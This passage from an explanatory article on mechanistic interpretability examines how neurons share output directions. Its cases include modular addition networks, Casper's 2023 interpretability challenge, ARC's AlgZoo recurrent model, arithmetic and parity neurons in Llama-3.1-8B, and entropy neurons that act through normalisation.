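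An irreducible representation is the counterpart of a frequency here. A representation assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination, and it is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. In modular addition, the matrix for a is a rotation by the angle ωa. Chughtai and colleagues propose that the network looks up the matrices for both inputs, multiplies them with its neurons, and compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer.

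The main S5 network learned two representations. The sign representation is a single number, 1 or −1, depending on whether the reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. The standard representation consists of 4 by 4 matrices. Together, the entries of the two representations give 1 + 16 = 17 output dimensions, out of 119 possible.

The hidden layer has 128 neurons, and they fall into separate groups:

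| Neurons | Number | Output dimensions | Share of output-weight variance in those dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 7 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Standard | 119 | 16 | 93.4% |
| Never active | 2 | – | – |

The seven sign neurons are an extreme case of output overlap because they all write along a single direction. They have to compute the product of two signs x and y, which no single ReLU neuron can do. Four neurons are enough, because |x + y| − |x − y| = 2xy when x and y are each 1 or −1, and each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. So the output of several sign neurons also has to be combined here, though perhaps not all seven are necessary.

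Interventions show that a close fit to an output direction is a poor indicator of importance. Removing the sign product from the activations raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to only 0.0009, whereas removing the standard product raised it to 7.55. Variance in the activations is an equally poor indicator. The product of the two matrices accounts for 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons, while terms that depend on one input alone account for about 77%. Chughtai and colleagues could remove those single-input terms without changing the loss.

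### Disputes over the algorithm

Researchers broadly agree about the output directions in these networks but not about the computation behind them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) distinguishes two algorithms for modular addition. In the Clock algorithm, which corresponds to Nanda's account, the network multiplies cosines and sines of the two inputs to add their angles. In the Pizza algorithm, it averages the two points on the circle and then needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. The Pizza logits have an extra factor, |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, so they are weak when a and b are about half a period apart.

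Yip and colleagues studied Pizza-type networks, but the Clock formula fitted the networks' logits better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. They trace this to a weaker second component in each neuron's input, usually at twice the main frequency. Its contribution to the logits is positive where the Pizza term is weak. The neurons write this correction along the same two output patterns, so it needs no extra output dimensions.

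Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They applied principal component analysis to the pre-ReLU inputs of all the neurons of one frequency. In both a Clock network and a Pizza network, two components accounted for over 99% of the variance. The points formed the filled disc that comes from adding two points on a circle, whereas the Clock algorithm predicts only the rim.

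If this holds in general, Yip and colleagues' integral should also describe networks with ordinary attention, such as Nanda's. It also means that the neurons of one frequency read from two dimensions and write to two dimensions. These neurons still differ because each has its own phase and so activates on different inputs.

Researchers disagree about whether networks trained on permutations multiply matrices at all. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reports that networks trained on S5 and on S6, the groups of reorderings of five and six items, use cosets instead. Cosets are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the set of all reorderings that move the first item to third place. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the claim that matrix multiplication is the universal method. They propose that neurons in modular addition similarly fire on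 "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle of the neuron's frequency.

The variance shares that Chughtai and colleagues measured cannot show whether the neurons detect cosets or multiply matrices. Any pattern over the answers that depends only on where the first item goes lies entirely in the 16 standard dimensions once its mean is removed. Neurons that detect cosets of this kind would therefore write to the same output subspace as ones that multiply matrices.

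## Worked case: 1,024 neurons and one yes-or-no output

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, built a small transformer for a 2023 interpretability contest. It has one layer with 1,024 ReLU neurons, and it reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Because the task has only two answers, all the neurons must share one output dimension, unlike in modular addition, so we can't learn anything about what this network learned by counting output directions.

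Let v_i be the amount by which neuron i raises the logit of 1 relative to the logit of 0 per unit of activation. The answer depends on the sign of

logit difference = a_1 v_1 + … + a_1024 v_1024 + (direct effect of the residual stream) + constant

The v_i differ only in sign and size. Anything else that distinguishes one neuron from another lies in what makes it fire.

### The secret rule

Casper invented a labelling rule, trained the network on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and challenged others to recover the rule from the weights. After the contest, Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, published it. For a first number x and a second number y, the rule computes a score z, starting from zero:

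1. Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to z.
4. If x + y < 133 and z is now below −3, add 5.5.
5. Answer 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

When x = 16, step 3 contributes −5. If y is 0 or 1, the score is −7 after step 3, step 4 raises it to −1.5, and the answer is 0. If y is from 2 to 48, the first condition also holds, so the score is −4 after step 3, step 4 raises it to 1.5, and the answer is 1. If y is 49 or more, step 2 no longer subtracts anything, so the score is −2. That is too high for step 4 to apply, and the answer is 0 again.

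The network gives the right answer for 98.6% of all pairs. Applying the rule to every pair gives 1 for about 43% of them. A table that ignores y and lists the more common answer for each x would be right about 85% of the time, so 85% is a better baseline than 50% for the figures below.

### Two filters joined by an AND

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found the first solution. Heimersheim posted it in May 2023, under the username StefanHex, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. They began by fixing each attention head's pattern at its average over all inputs. The residual stream between attention and MLP is then the sum of a constant vector, a vector that depends on x, and a vector that depends on y. Its component along any direction has the form f(x) + g(y), where f and g are lists of numbers computable from the weights.

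They then applied principal component analysis to the residual stream at this point. In the plane of the first two components, two straight lines separate most of the inputs that the network labels 1 from those it labels 0. The network answers 1 roughly when

f_1(x) + g_1(y) > t_1 and f_2(x) + g_2(y) > t_2

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn call the two sums "filters". In their account, the embeddings and attention do most of the computation, and the MLP only combines the two conditions.

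That takes very little. Let u and v be the amounts by which the two sums exceed their thresholds. Both are positive exactly when the smaller one is, and

min(u, v) = u − ReLU(u − v)

The skip connection around the MLP can carry u to the output, so with suitable weights a single neuron could compute the rest. There is therefore no reason an AND of two filters should need 1,024 neurons, though the trained network might not work with only one.

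After the MLP, a straight line in the plane of the leading components separates the two answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unembedding is linear, so a flat boundary always separates the network's own answers in the final residual stream, whatever the MLP has computed. The only new information in the plot is that two components are enough to show the separation.

### Which percentages measure accuracy

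Some of the reported percentages compare answers with the true labels, and others compare them with the answers of a network:

| What produced the answers | Agreement | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 98.6% | True labels |
| Network with fixed attention | 92.7% | True labels |
| Network with fixed attention | 92.9% | Full network |
| Two lines fitted to the full network | 97.4% | Full network |
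| Two lines fitted to the fixed-attention network | 97.9% | Fixed-attention network |
| The same two lines | 91.5% | Full network |

The two filters therefore describe the fixed-attention network well, but that network disagrees with the original on about one pair in fourteen.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also ran resampling tests, following a method called causal scrubbing. The idea is to replace everything that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the answers should stay the same. They made the replacements in the 128 principal components of the residual stream before the MLP:

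| Values replaced | Full network | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| All components except the first three | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| All components except the first two | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| In addition, each filter's value, using one from the same side of its threshold | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| In addition, either filter's value wherever the other filter fails | 94.1% | 88.8% |

Their post's summary defines the measure behind these figures as agreement with the unmodified full network, but the results section defines it as accuracy on the true labels, with a maximum of 98.6% for the full network and 92.9% for the fixed-attention network. The summary is probably right, because one score is 99.3%, which is above the stated maximum, and random replacements would have to correct half of the full network's errors to reach it. Also, 92.9% is the fixed-attention network's agreement with the full network, while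 its accuracy is 92.7%.

If so, the full set of replacements changes about 6% of the full network's answers, whereas the loss given in the post is around 4%. Accuracy on the true labels would be between 92.7% and 95.5%, well above the 85% that a table of x values achieves.

The last row is the best evidence for an AND. Once one filter fails, the other's value should no longer matter, and replacing it causes almost no further drop. The previous step causes a three-point drop in the full network, so the network also uses how far a value lies from its threshold. In another test, random vectors were added to the residual stream. The two lines predicted the new answers when the vectors were short but not when they were long, so the MLP behaves like an AND gate only near its normal inputs.

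All of these tests treat the MLP as a single unit and so say nothing about how many of its neurons are necessary.

### Four neurons that reproduce most answers

A second researcher later analysed the same network neuron by neuron. For every pair of inputs, this analysis multiplies a neuron's activation by its v_i, which gives the size and direction of its vote. Plotting the votes on a grid, with a row for each x and y running from left to right, showed that the neurons with strong votes fall into five families:

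- votes for 1 across the whole row
- votes for 1 at the right end
- votes for 0 at the left end
- votes for 0 at the right end
- votes for 1 at the left end, a small family

Sums of such votes can produce every pattern in the rule's rows. In the row for x = 16, votes for 0 outweigh a general vote for 1 at both ends but not in the middle.

The researcher picked one neuron from each of the first four families and set the other 1,020 neurons, the residual stream's direct effect and the MLP's output bias to zero. The four neurons still received their normal inputs from the embeddings and attention. The researcher added up their contributions to the output and counted a positive sum as a 1. These answers matched the full network's in 98.7% of cases.

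So the four neurons contain nearly all the information needed to reproduce the answers. But agreement depends only on the sign of the sum, so one neuron can easily represent its family. Suppose each family has 100 neurons with the same pattern of votes. Keeping one from each family divides every logit difference by 100 and changes no answer. A difference of 20, which makes the network almost certain, would become 0.2, or a probability of only 55%. The loss would rise greatly while agreement stayed at 100%.

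The researcher also chose the four deliberately, from about 46 billion possible sets of four. A search cannot get 98.7% agreement from neurons unrelated to the task, but it can find a set whose errors happen to cancel. The analysis doesn't include repeated random draws of one neuron from each family, which would show whether any member can stand in for the rest.

The researcher tested a smaller classifier built from parts of the network, so the result doesn't show that the original network could lose 1,020 neurons. In the original network, the residual stream and the bias also contribute to the logit difference, and training balanced them against the full set of neurons. If only four neurons remained, the residual stream and the bias might dominate. Testing removal would require deleting the other 1,020 neurons and leaving everything else in place.

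The similar grids within a family don't make its members duplicates either, since exact merging requires proportional input weights and biases.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts are more similar than their descriptions suggest. With attention fixed, each neuron's input, like a filter, has the form f(x) + g(y) plus a constant. If two components of the residual stream carry most of the relevant information, each neuron switches on along a line in the plane that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn plotted. The neurons that push the output toward 0 at the left and right ends might then be detecting failures of the two filters. The general push toward 1 would prevail only where neither filter fails, which is an AND. Comparing the four neurons' input weights with the two filter directions could test this, but neither analysis does so.

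They disagree more clearly about attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected its variation to be mostly noise that the network had learned to correct for. The second researcher found that letting one of the eight heads vary raised agreement with the full network from 92.9% to 97.1%, and letting two vary raised it to 98.9%, and concluded that these heads carry information about y. A linear classifier could recover x from the residual stream after attention in every case, but y in only 78% of cases.

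Those figures show that the variation in two heads matters, but they fit both explanations, because a network that has learned to correct for a disturbance will also make mistakes when the disturbance is removed. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn predicted that a network trained with fixed attention from the start would do almost as well. Training one would be a much better test, but they did not report doing so.

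Casper objected that the first solution did not explain why the network's mistakes cluster near the curved boundaries, even though it learned the irregular horizontal bars so well. The imprecise information about y offers a partial explanation. The second researcher found no mistakes in rows where the answer never changes, and rows with two changes tend to have more mistakes than rows with one. The bars come from step 3 of the rule, which depends only on x. The network saw about 56 training pairs for each x, so it could learn a separate value for each without representing x^1.5 or division by 8.

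That also makes the original rule hard to recover. Many different programs produce the same table of values for x, and the network's errors blur the curves that might have identified steps 1 and 2. Neither solution recovered the rule, but Casper still declared the challenge solved, "just with an asterisk", because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had explained much of how the network works and argued convincingly that its weights do not contain the rule.

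Casper took this as evidence that networks often interpolate between training examples instead of learning a program. The second researcher replied that the two are compatible, since a network might have coherent rules for the rows and use pattern matching to place the points where the answer changes. The same researcher also set the weights of a similar transformer by hand so that it followed the labelling rule perfectly. This proves that a transformer can run such an algorithm, but not that the trained one does.

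### Sixteen neurons that are hard to spare

A much smaller network seems to have the opposite combination, with several output dimensions and no spare neurons. It comes from *AlgZoo* (January 2026), the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny models. The network is recurrent, not a transformer. It reads ten numbers one at a time, and after each number its 16 ReLU neurons compute new activations from that number and their previous activations. After the last number, a matrix turns the activations into ten logits, one for each possible position of the second-largest number. The network has 432 parameters and picks the correct position 95.3% of the time.

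ARC worked out approximately what five of the neurons compute. One holds the largest number seen before the latest input, or zero if none was positive. Another holds the amount by which the latest input exceeds that maximum. After the inputs 1 and 4 they hold 1 and 3, and after a third input of 2 they hold 4 and 0. Their sum is the current maximum, which neither neuron consistently holds by itself. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC does not consider the network understood. To meet its standard, ARC would have to estimate the network's accuracy from the weights as precisely as it could by testing random inputs with the same amount of compute.

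Readers worked on the problem in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that the recurrent input to four of the neurons is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. The fit has an R² of 0.992, though only about 0.95 on some subsets. That reader had not examined most of the other neurons or how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

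Another reader, Martin Keane, worked out which neurons are active at each step for given positions of the two largest numbers, then combined the remaining steps into one matrix from activations to logits. The top three singular values account for 94–98% of the logit variance when the largest number comes first, and the top one alone accounts for 87–93% when the second-largest comes first. But Keane also reported that almost every ablation greatly reduces accuracy.

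These two observations are compatible. A neuron in a recurrent network affects the other neurons at every later step, so removing it can do damage long before the output matrix is applied. Each pair of positions also has its own matrix, and these matrices can each be low-dimensional without all sharing the same few directions.

The comments are still thin evidence. Both observations come from the working notes of one person, Keane, who said the notes contained "a fair amount of hand waving". Keane shared code for the output analysis but gave no figures for the ablations. ARC replied encouragingly but asked for a derivation from the weights instead of observed correlations. The findings are useful as hypotheses to test, but supporting the claim that every neuron matters would require a table of accuracies after each neuron is removed.

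The smallest network in ARC's case study, which needs no such table, has two neurons and reads two numbers, x_0 and x_1, so its logits again have only one dimension that matters. ARC gives a version with hand-set weights that is always right. After the network reads the second number, its neurons hold ReLU(x_1 − x_0) and ReLU(x_0 − x_1). The first raises the logit of position 0 and lowers that of position 1 by the same amount, and the second does the reverse. Removing either neuron would leave the network unable to favour the position whose logit that neuron raises.

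## Groups of neurons that share output directions in large language models

A layer of a large language model contributes to thousands of tasks, whereas a network trained only to add can devote almost all its neurons to addition. Researchers studying large models therefore usually pick one behaviour and look for the neurons responsible for it. The groups they find are small, and the best-studied ones are in early or middle layers. Neurons in these layers can share an output direction in the residual stream without sharing one in logit space.

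### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B addition problems with numbers from 1 to 100, and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" To find where the model holds the sum in an addition problem, they used distributed alignment search to train the 16-dimensional subspace described earlier. If the subspace holds the sum, copying its value from 6 + 8 into 20 + 31 should make the model answer 14. Copying the value after the MLP of layer 18 (the layers run from 0 to 31) gave the expected answer for 96.6% of the test pairs.

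They then selected the 28 neurons in that layer with an overlap score above 0.4, so these neurons share an output subspace partly because of how they were selected. The researchers tried up to 16 dimensions and kept the number that worked best, which for addition was 16, the largest they tried, so 16 isn't a measured rank.

The neurons' activations are more informative, because the researchers did not use them to select the neurons. Each neuron's average activation is periodic in the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. To find the directions the neurons write to, the researchers trained linear probes to read the sine and cosine of 2πn/T from the residual stream, where n is the sum, for every period T up to 150. The two probe directions for each period span a plane. Neurons that fire with period 5 also write to the plane for period 5, and neurons with different periods have orthogonal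 output vectors. Neurons in modular addition networks also have matching input and output frequencies.

All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position in every plane. This is consistent with the model sometimes answering 114 instead of 14 when the researchers copied the sum from a question about months into an addition problem. Period 2 needs only one direction because its sine is zero at every whole number, so the six periods need 11 of the 16 dimensions. The other five can hold other information, such as whether the sum is above 100.

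Six of the neurons have period 5, although two vectors are enough to span a plane. That doesn't make four of them surplus, because the neurons also have to compute the position in the plane. Let p and q be the cosine and sine for the first number, and r and s those for the second. The cosine and sine for the sum are

cos = r(p + q) − q(r + s)

sin = r(p + q) + p(s − r)

which takes three different products. A neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two projections, but one of them first passes through SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Since SiLU(g) − SiLU(−g) = g, a pair of neurons can compute one product exactly, and six neurons can compute all three. Llama's six neurons may work differently. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly one number through one projection and the other number through the other, as this scheme requires. On plain addition problems, all of them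 mix the two numbers.

The researchers tested the neurons by setting activations in layer 18 to zero or reversing their signs. The accuracies for the calendar tasks are for offsets of up to one full cycle, such as 1 to 12 months:

| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | Without the other 14,308 | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 3% | 0.5% |
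| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 20% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 15% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 16% | 4% |

Removing about 500 times as many neurons from the same layer does much less damage than removing the 28, so the size of the disturbance is unlikely to explain the drop. Reversing the signs does more damage than removal because it rotates the vector in each plane by 180 degrees. For period 10, this moves the vector to the position of a sum 5 higher.

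### Two parity neurons with nearly the same output direction

These ablations treat the 28 neurons as a group, so they don't show whether each one is needed. Feucht and colleagues also removed only the two neurons with period 2, which moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. The rest of the network therefore does not fully replace this pair.

The output vectors of these two neurons are nearly parallel within the 16-dimensional subspace, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, but the neurons push in opposite directions because one of them always has a negative activation. That neuron responds when both numbers are even. The other fires when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. Their effects hardly cancel because they respond to different problems.

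In a gated MLP, the sign of such a cosine means nothing by itself. Let g and u be the vectors through which a neuron reads the residual stream x. The neuron adds

SiLU(g · x) (u · x) w

to the stream. Reversing both u and w leaves this unchanged for every x. Doing so to one of the parity neurons would give exactly the same model, but with a cosine of −0.997. To tell whether two neurons push the same way, one has to multiply each output vector by the neuron's activation on the same input.

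The similarity also applies only inside the subspace, and the full output vectors may be less alike.

### From the sum to the answer

The 28 neurons write to the middle of the network, and 13 more layers process the result before the unembedding. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to output "February" rather than "14", because 14 − 12 = 2 and February is the second month. At layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

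The same content in the same residual-stream directions can therefore raise the logit of "14" in one prompt and of "February" in another. The neuron-logit map W_L cannot show this because it assigns each neuron one fixed pattern over the tokens. Later layers must convert the shared content into each prompt's answer token, but the study does not explain how. Probes for the circular arrangement of the answer months and weekdays became reliable at the final position only in layers 22 to 25.

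### Six neurons after "an"

Shilov and colleagues searched the same model without choosing a task first. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the predicted token by multiplying its activation by a gradient, and kept the five most influential neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together unusually often and divided the resulting network into groups they call communities. To check the influence scores, they ranked the neurons of layer 18 on arithmetic prompts. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons for plain addition, and 14 of the 15 that also pass the overlap threshold for weekdays.

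The six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" are one of these communities. They are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, which together have 86,016 neurons. Removing the six gave the median KL divergence of 4.99 mentioned earlier, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". The researchers then kept the six and removed everything else in those layers' MLPs except four "always-on" neurons, which rank among the most influential on over a fifth of all prompts. The median was then only 0.053, so most predictions were almost unchanged.

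Removing the six neurons along with everything else except the always-on neurons gave a lower median (3.15) than removing the six alone. Perhaps the other neurons favour words that begin with consonants when the six are missing, but the study does not test this.

To see how the six divide the work, the researchers tried all 64 subsets of them on 100 prompts, with the rest of the six MLP layers removed except for the always-on neurons. Some of the results were:

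| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron is the strongest by itself, but the other five work almost perfectly without it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally and several different combinations are enough.

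As with accuracy in the earlier two-neuron example, this pattern can arise even if no neuron compensates for another. Suppose words with a consonant would lead words with a vowel by 5 logits without the six neurons, and each neuron always adds 2 logits to the words with a vowel. Removing one neuron gives a KL divergence of 0.004, removing three gives 0.31, and removing all six gives about 5. Removing any one neuron has little effect because the other five still put the words with a vowel 5 logits ahead. Testing whether the real neurons also adjust to each other's absence would require repeating the subset test with logit differences.

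The experiments also don't show that the six neurons share a logit direction. KL divergence measures how much a prediction changes, but not which tokens become more or less likely. Seventeen layers separate the last of these neurons from the unembedding, so the six could add to one direction in the residual stream or supply different signals that later layers combine. The researchers suggest that some communities may repeatedly reinforce one or two shared directions, but they do not compare output vectors. They also left the last two layers out of the search because influence there seemed less concentrated in a few neurons, although W_L would have been most useful in the final layer.

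Not every community is redundant. One community of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy names, such as filenames, from earlier in the text. Removing one of its neurons, in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Communities of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts. On these prompts, removing the community's neurons from the tested layers changed the prediction substantially, while keeping only those neurons and the always-on ones in those layers' MLPs changed it little. Communities explained at least four layers at once on 8.7% of prompts, and at least twelve on 3.3%. In a smaller run, the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts and randomly reshuffled ones covered 2.9%, so about 3% coverage is possible without meaningful groups. The true share of behaviours that depend on a few neurons could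 be well above 10%, because the search covers only the last position of each prompt and can miss overlapping groups.

### Neurons that cancel within one layer

The parity neurons push in opposite directions on different inputs. Neurons can also oppose each other on the same input, and much of what they do then cancels out in the layer's total output. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, measured this in the last MLP layers of two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

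The prompts involve two names, each with an attribute, and a question whose answer is one of two words, such as "red" or "blue". Shu added a vector that represents the relation between the two attributes to an attention layer's output, and measured how this edit changed the difference between the two answer logits. As in the yes-or-no network, the neurons can differ here only in the sign and size of their contributions. If t_1 to t_n are the contributions of the parts into which one divides the network, the degree of cancellation is

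R = (t_1 + … + t_n)² / (t_1² + … + t_n²)

R averages 1 when the signs are random. A value below 1 means the parts tend to cancel, and a value above 1 means they reinforce each other.

R depends on how one divides the network. Suppose three neurons contribute 4, −3 and 1. Their total is 2, and R is 2²/(4² + 3² + 1²) = 4/26, or about 0.15. Pooling the first two neurons gives contributions of 1 and 1. The total is still 2, but R rises to 4/2 = 2, which suggests reinforcement instead of cancellation.

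Shu found the same kind of masking in both models. Shu first divided each network into four broad routes, such as those through attention or the MLP. With this division, the edit's R was only 0.03 lower than that of a random edit of the same size in Qwen, and 0.05 lower in Llama. Shu then separated an eighth of the last layer's neurons, chosen using other examples, from the rest of the layer. The gaps grew to 0.11 and 0.17, although the prompts, edits and total effects were the same.

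If a group of neurons opposes the edit's effect, as this account holds, weakening the group's response should make the effect larger. Shu reduced the response of selected neurons by 10% and tested 256 new pairs of names. The effect grew by 0.00014 logits in Qwen and 0.00006 in Llama. These increases were very small, but clearly above zero and larger than those for control groups that responded equally strongly. The experiment supports the predicted direction of the change, but does not show that the cancellation matters much for the models' answers.

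Whether neurons oppose an effect also depends on which logits are compared. In a vision transformer, weakening one group of 384 neurons increased the effect of a changed background on the logit difference between two bird classes, but reduced its effect on the difference between two other classes. A description such as "opposing neuron" therefore has to specify the logit difference.

Cancellation also makes group ablations harder to interpret. In the example above, removing the first two neurons together lowers the total by only 1, while removing the first alone lowers it by 4. When removing a whole group has a small effect, its members may still have large, opposite effects.

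### Neurons for frequent and rare tokens

The clearest case of a direction shared across the whole vocabulary is token frequency. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes "token frequency neurons" in the final MLP layer, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Depending on the sign of the neuron's contribution, this moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies. In Pythia-410M, a substantial part of these neurons' effect went through this one logit direction.

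Some of the overlap along this direction could come from the unembedding alone. Token frequency neurons stand out from the other neurons in their layer, but comparing them with random vectors of the same length would show how much of their overlap is learned.

In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) replaced the activation of each neuron in the last MLP layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models with that neuron's average and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. About 1% of the neurons had a larger effect than expected from the trend across the other influential neurons. They found no such group for common tokens.

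The activations of these rare-token neurons were somewhat more alike than those of random neurons. Explaining 95% of the variance in their activations took 0.72 to 0.81 dimensions per neuron, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 for random groups. This comparison measures similarity in when the neurons fire, rather than in their output directions.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes rare-token neurons as coordinated but scattered, with no dedicated module. The evidence that they are scattered is weaker than this suggests, because their activations formed clearer clusters than those of random neurons in all five models tested, with modularity scores of 0.27 to 0.39 against 0.15 to 0.19. Liu and colleagues concluded that the neurons are not clustered because the difference was statistically significant in only one model.

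*Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, separates neurons that boost rare tokens from neurons that suppress them and compares their weights. The average cosine similarity between weight vectors was 0.03 to 0.14 among boosting neurons and 0.09 to 0.17 among suppressing neurons, compared with 0.01 to 0.09 among random neurons. The paper does not specify whether these are input or output weights, and input weights would have no bearing on output overlap. If they are output weights, the neurons are far from all pointing the same way. The similarity between the two groups was also positive, at 0.05 to 0.15, though one might expect it to be negative if they wrote in opposite directions along a shared axis.

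Some rare-token neurons may be token frequency neurons, because output opposite to the frequency direction raises the logits of all rare tokens. This would be easy to test by projecting their columns in W_L onto the frequency direction, since the neurons are all in the last layer.

### What carries over from small networks

Experiments on large models have shown that a few neurons can be essential to a behaviour, and that neurons with aligned output vectors can push in opposite directions. Some neurons in the final layer also share a direction in logit space, the frequency direction. None of these studies decomposes W_L for a whole layer and compares it with random output vectors, so the claim that most neurons in such a layer write along a few logit directions remains an extrapolation. In the modular addition network, 433 of 512 neurons belong to five frequencies, whereas the 28 addition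 neurons are only 0.2% of their layer, and the rest may write in almost any direction.

One explanation for surplus neurons in small networks is that each neuron develops largely independently of the others. This explanation is also untested in large language models. Llama's addition neurons resemble the groups in modular addition networks in their periods and output planes, but Feucht and colleagues did not follow these neurons through training. They also caution that the mechanism may not generalise to other models.

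## Neurons that write where the unembedding barely reads

In the earlier six-neuron example, keeping only the first two components of W_L discards neuron 6, which writes a large vector, (0, 0, 5), along a direction that has little direct effect on the logits. The neuron can still change the prediction because the final normalisation divides by a number s that depends on the whole residual stream, including this direction.

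### Lowering confidence by adding length

Suppose the model uses RMSNorm and the residual stream without neuron 6 is (1, 1, 1). Its root mean square is 1, so the division changes nothing. Now neuron 6 fires with an activation of 0.8 and adds (0, 0, 4). The stream becomes (1, 1, 5), its root mean square is √(27/3) = 3, and the normalisation divides every logit by 3:

| Neuron 6 | s | Logits of A, B, C, D | Probability of A | Entropy |
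|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 3.1, 0.9, −1.1, −2.9 | 89% | 0.41 |
| On | 3 | 1.17, 0.17, −0.50, −0.83 | 59% | 1.09 |
| Off, but s held at 3 | 3 | 1.03, 0.30, −0.37, −0.97 | 54% | 1.14 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when the model is certain and 1.39 when all four tokens are equally likely. Switching the neuron on raises the probability of A from 54% to 59% when s is held at 3, but lowers it from 89% to 59% when s is free to change.

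The tokens keep the same order in every row because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot reorder them. The order can still change if the neuron's small direct effect reverses two nearly tied tokens. In LayerNorm models, the learned bias can also change the order, because the model adds the bias after the division, so the bias becomes larger relative to the other terms.

Neurons can also use such a direction to raise confidence. If the stream already has a component n along the direction, adding a to that component changes the stream's squared length by 2na + a². In the example, n is 1 and a is 4, so the squared length grows by 24. If a were −1, the squared length would fall by 1 and the model would become slightly more confident.

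W_L doesn't show any of this, because a change in s multiplies whatever logits the model currently has.

### How to find entropy neurons

Final-layer neurons that work mainly this way are called entropy neurons. To find them in GPT-2 Small, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* looks for neurons with large output weights that affect all tokens almost equally. It computes the cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and each token's row of W_U, then the variance of these similarities over the vocabulary. Six neurons have a low variance and a long output vector. These vectors stayed long despite weight decay, so they probably do something useful.

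The singular values of W_U drop sharply to nearly zero around number 755 of 768. All six neurons write almost exclusively into the singular directions after the drop, which the paper calls an effective null space. These directions are probably why GPT-2 Small appeared to be 757 dimensions wide in the test by Carlini and colleagues. The paper then computes a score, ρ, for each neuron's overlap with this space. Because the space covers 12 of the 768 dimensions, a random vector would score about 0.125.

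Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, may help create the space. In a version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout, the singular values of W_U were generally lower than in one trained without it, and the gap was widest for about the ten smallest.

In other models it is less clear where the null space begins. Xu studied ten models, not including GPT-2. Only the two Qwen3 models have singular values near zero in the bottom 5%, and each has only two or three. The squared singular values in that band still average 31–41% of the overall mean. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) describes the null space as starting at a sharp drop, but its null spaces make up exactly 2.34% of the width in four of five models. That looks more like a fixed proportion than a drop located separately in each spectrum.

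### Holding the normalisation fixed

A high ρ shows only where a neuron writes. To test whether it acts through s, the 2024 study replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss, once with s recomputed (the total effect) and once with s held at its original value (the direct effect). The two effects were nearly equal for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for the six entropy neurons the direct effect was clearly smaller, in some cases only a small fraction of the total.

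The study summarises this as 1 − direct effect / total effect. This measure is about 0.8 for the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but 0.3 to 0.4 in Pythia and Gemma 2B. It is not strictly a share, because it uses absolute values, which hide the signs. In the example above, if A is the right answer, removing neuron 6 lowers the loss by 0.41 in total but raises it by 0.10 when s is fixed. The measure is then 0.76, even though the change through s is larger than the total change.

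Baroni and colleagues tested this more drastically with GPT-2 models that run without normalisation, in which a constant replaces s. Replacing the activation of any of the three strongest entropy neurons with its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation. The effect was also weaker in a control model fine-tuned for the same number of steps with normalisation, so fine-tuning explains part of the weakening but not why the effect disappeared completely.

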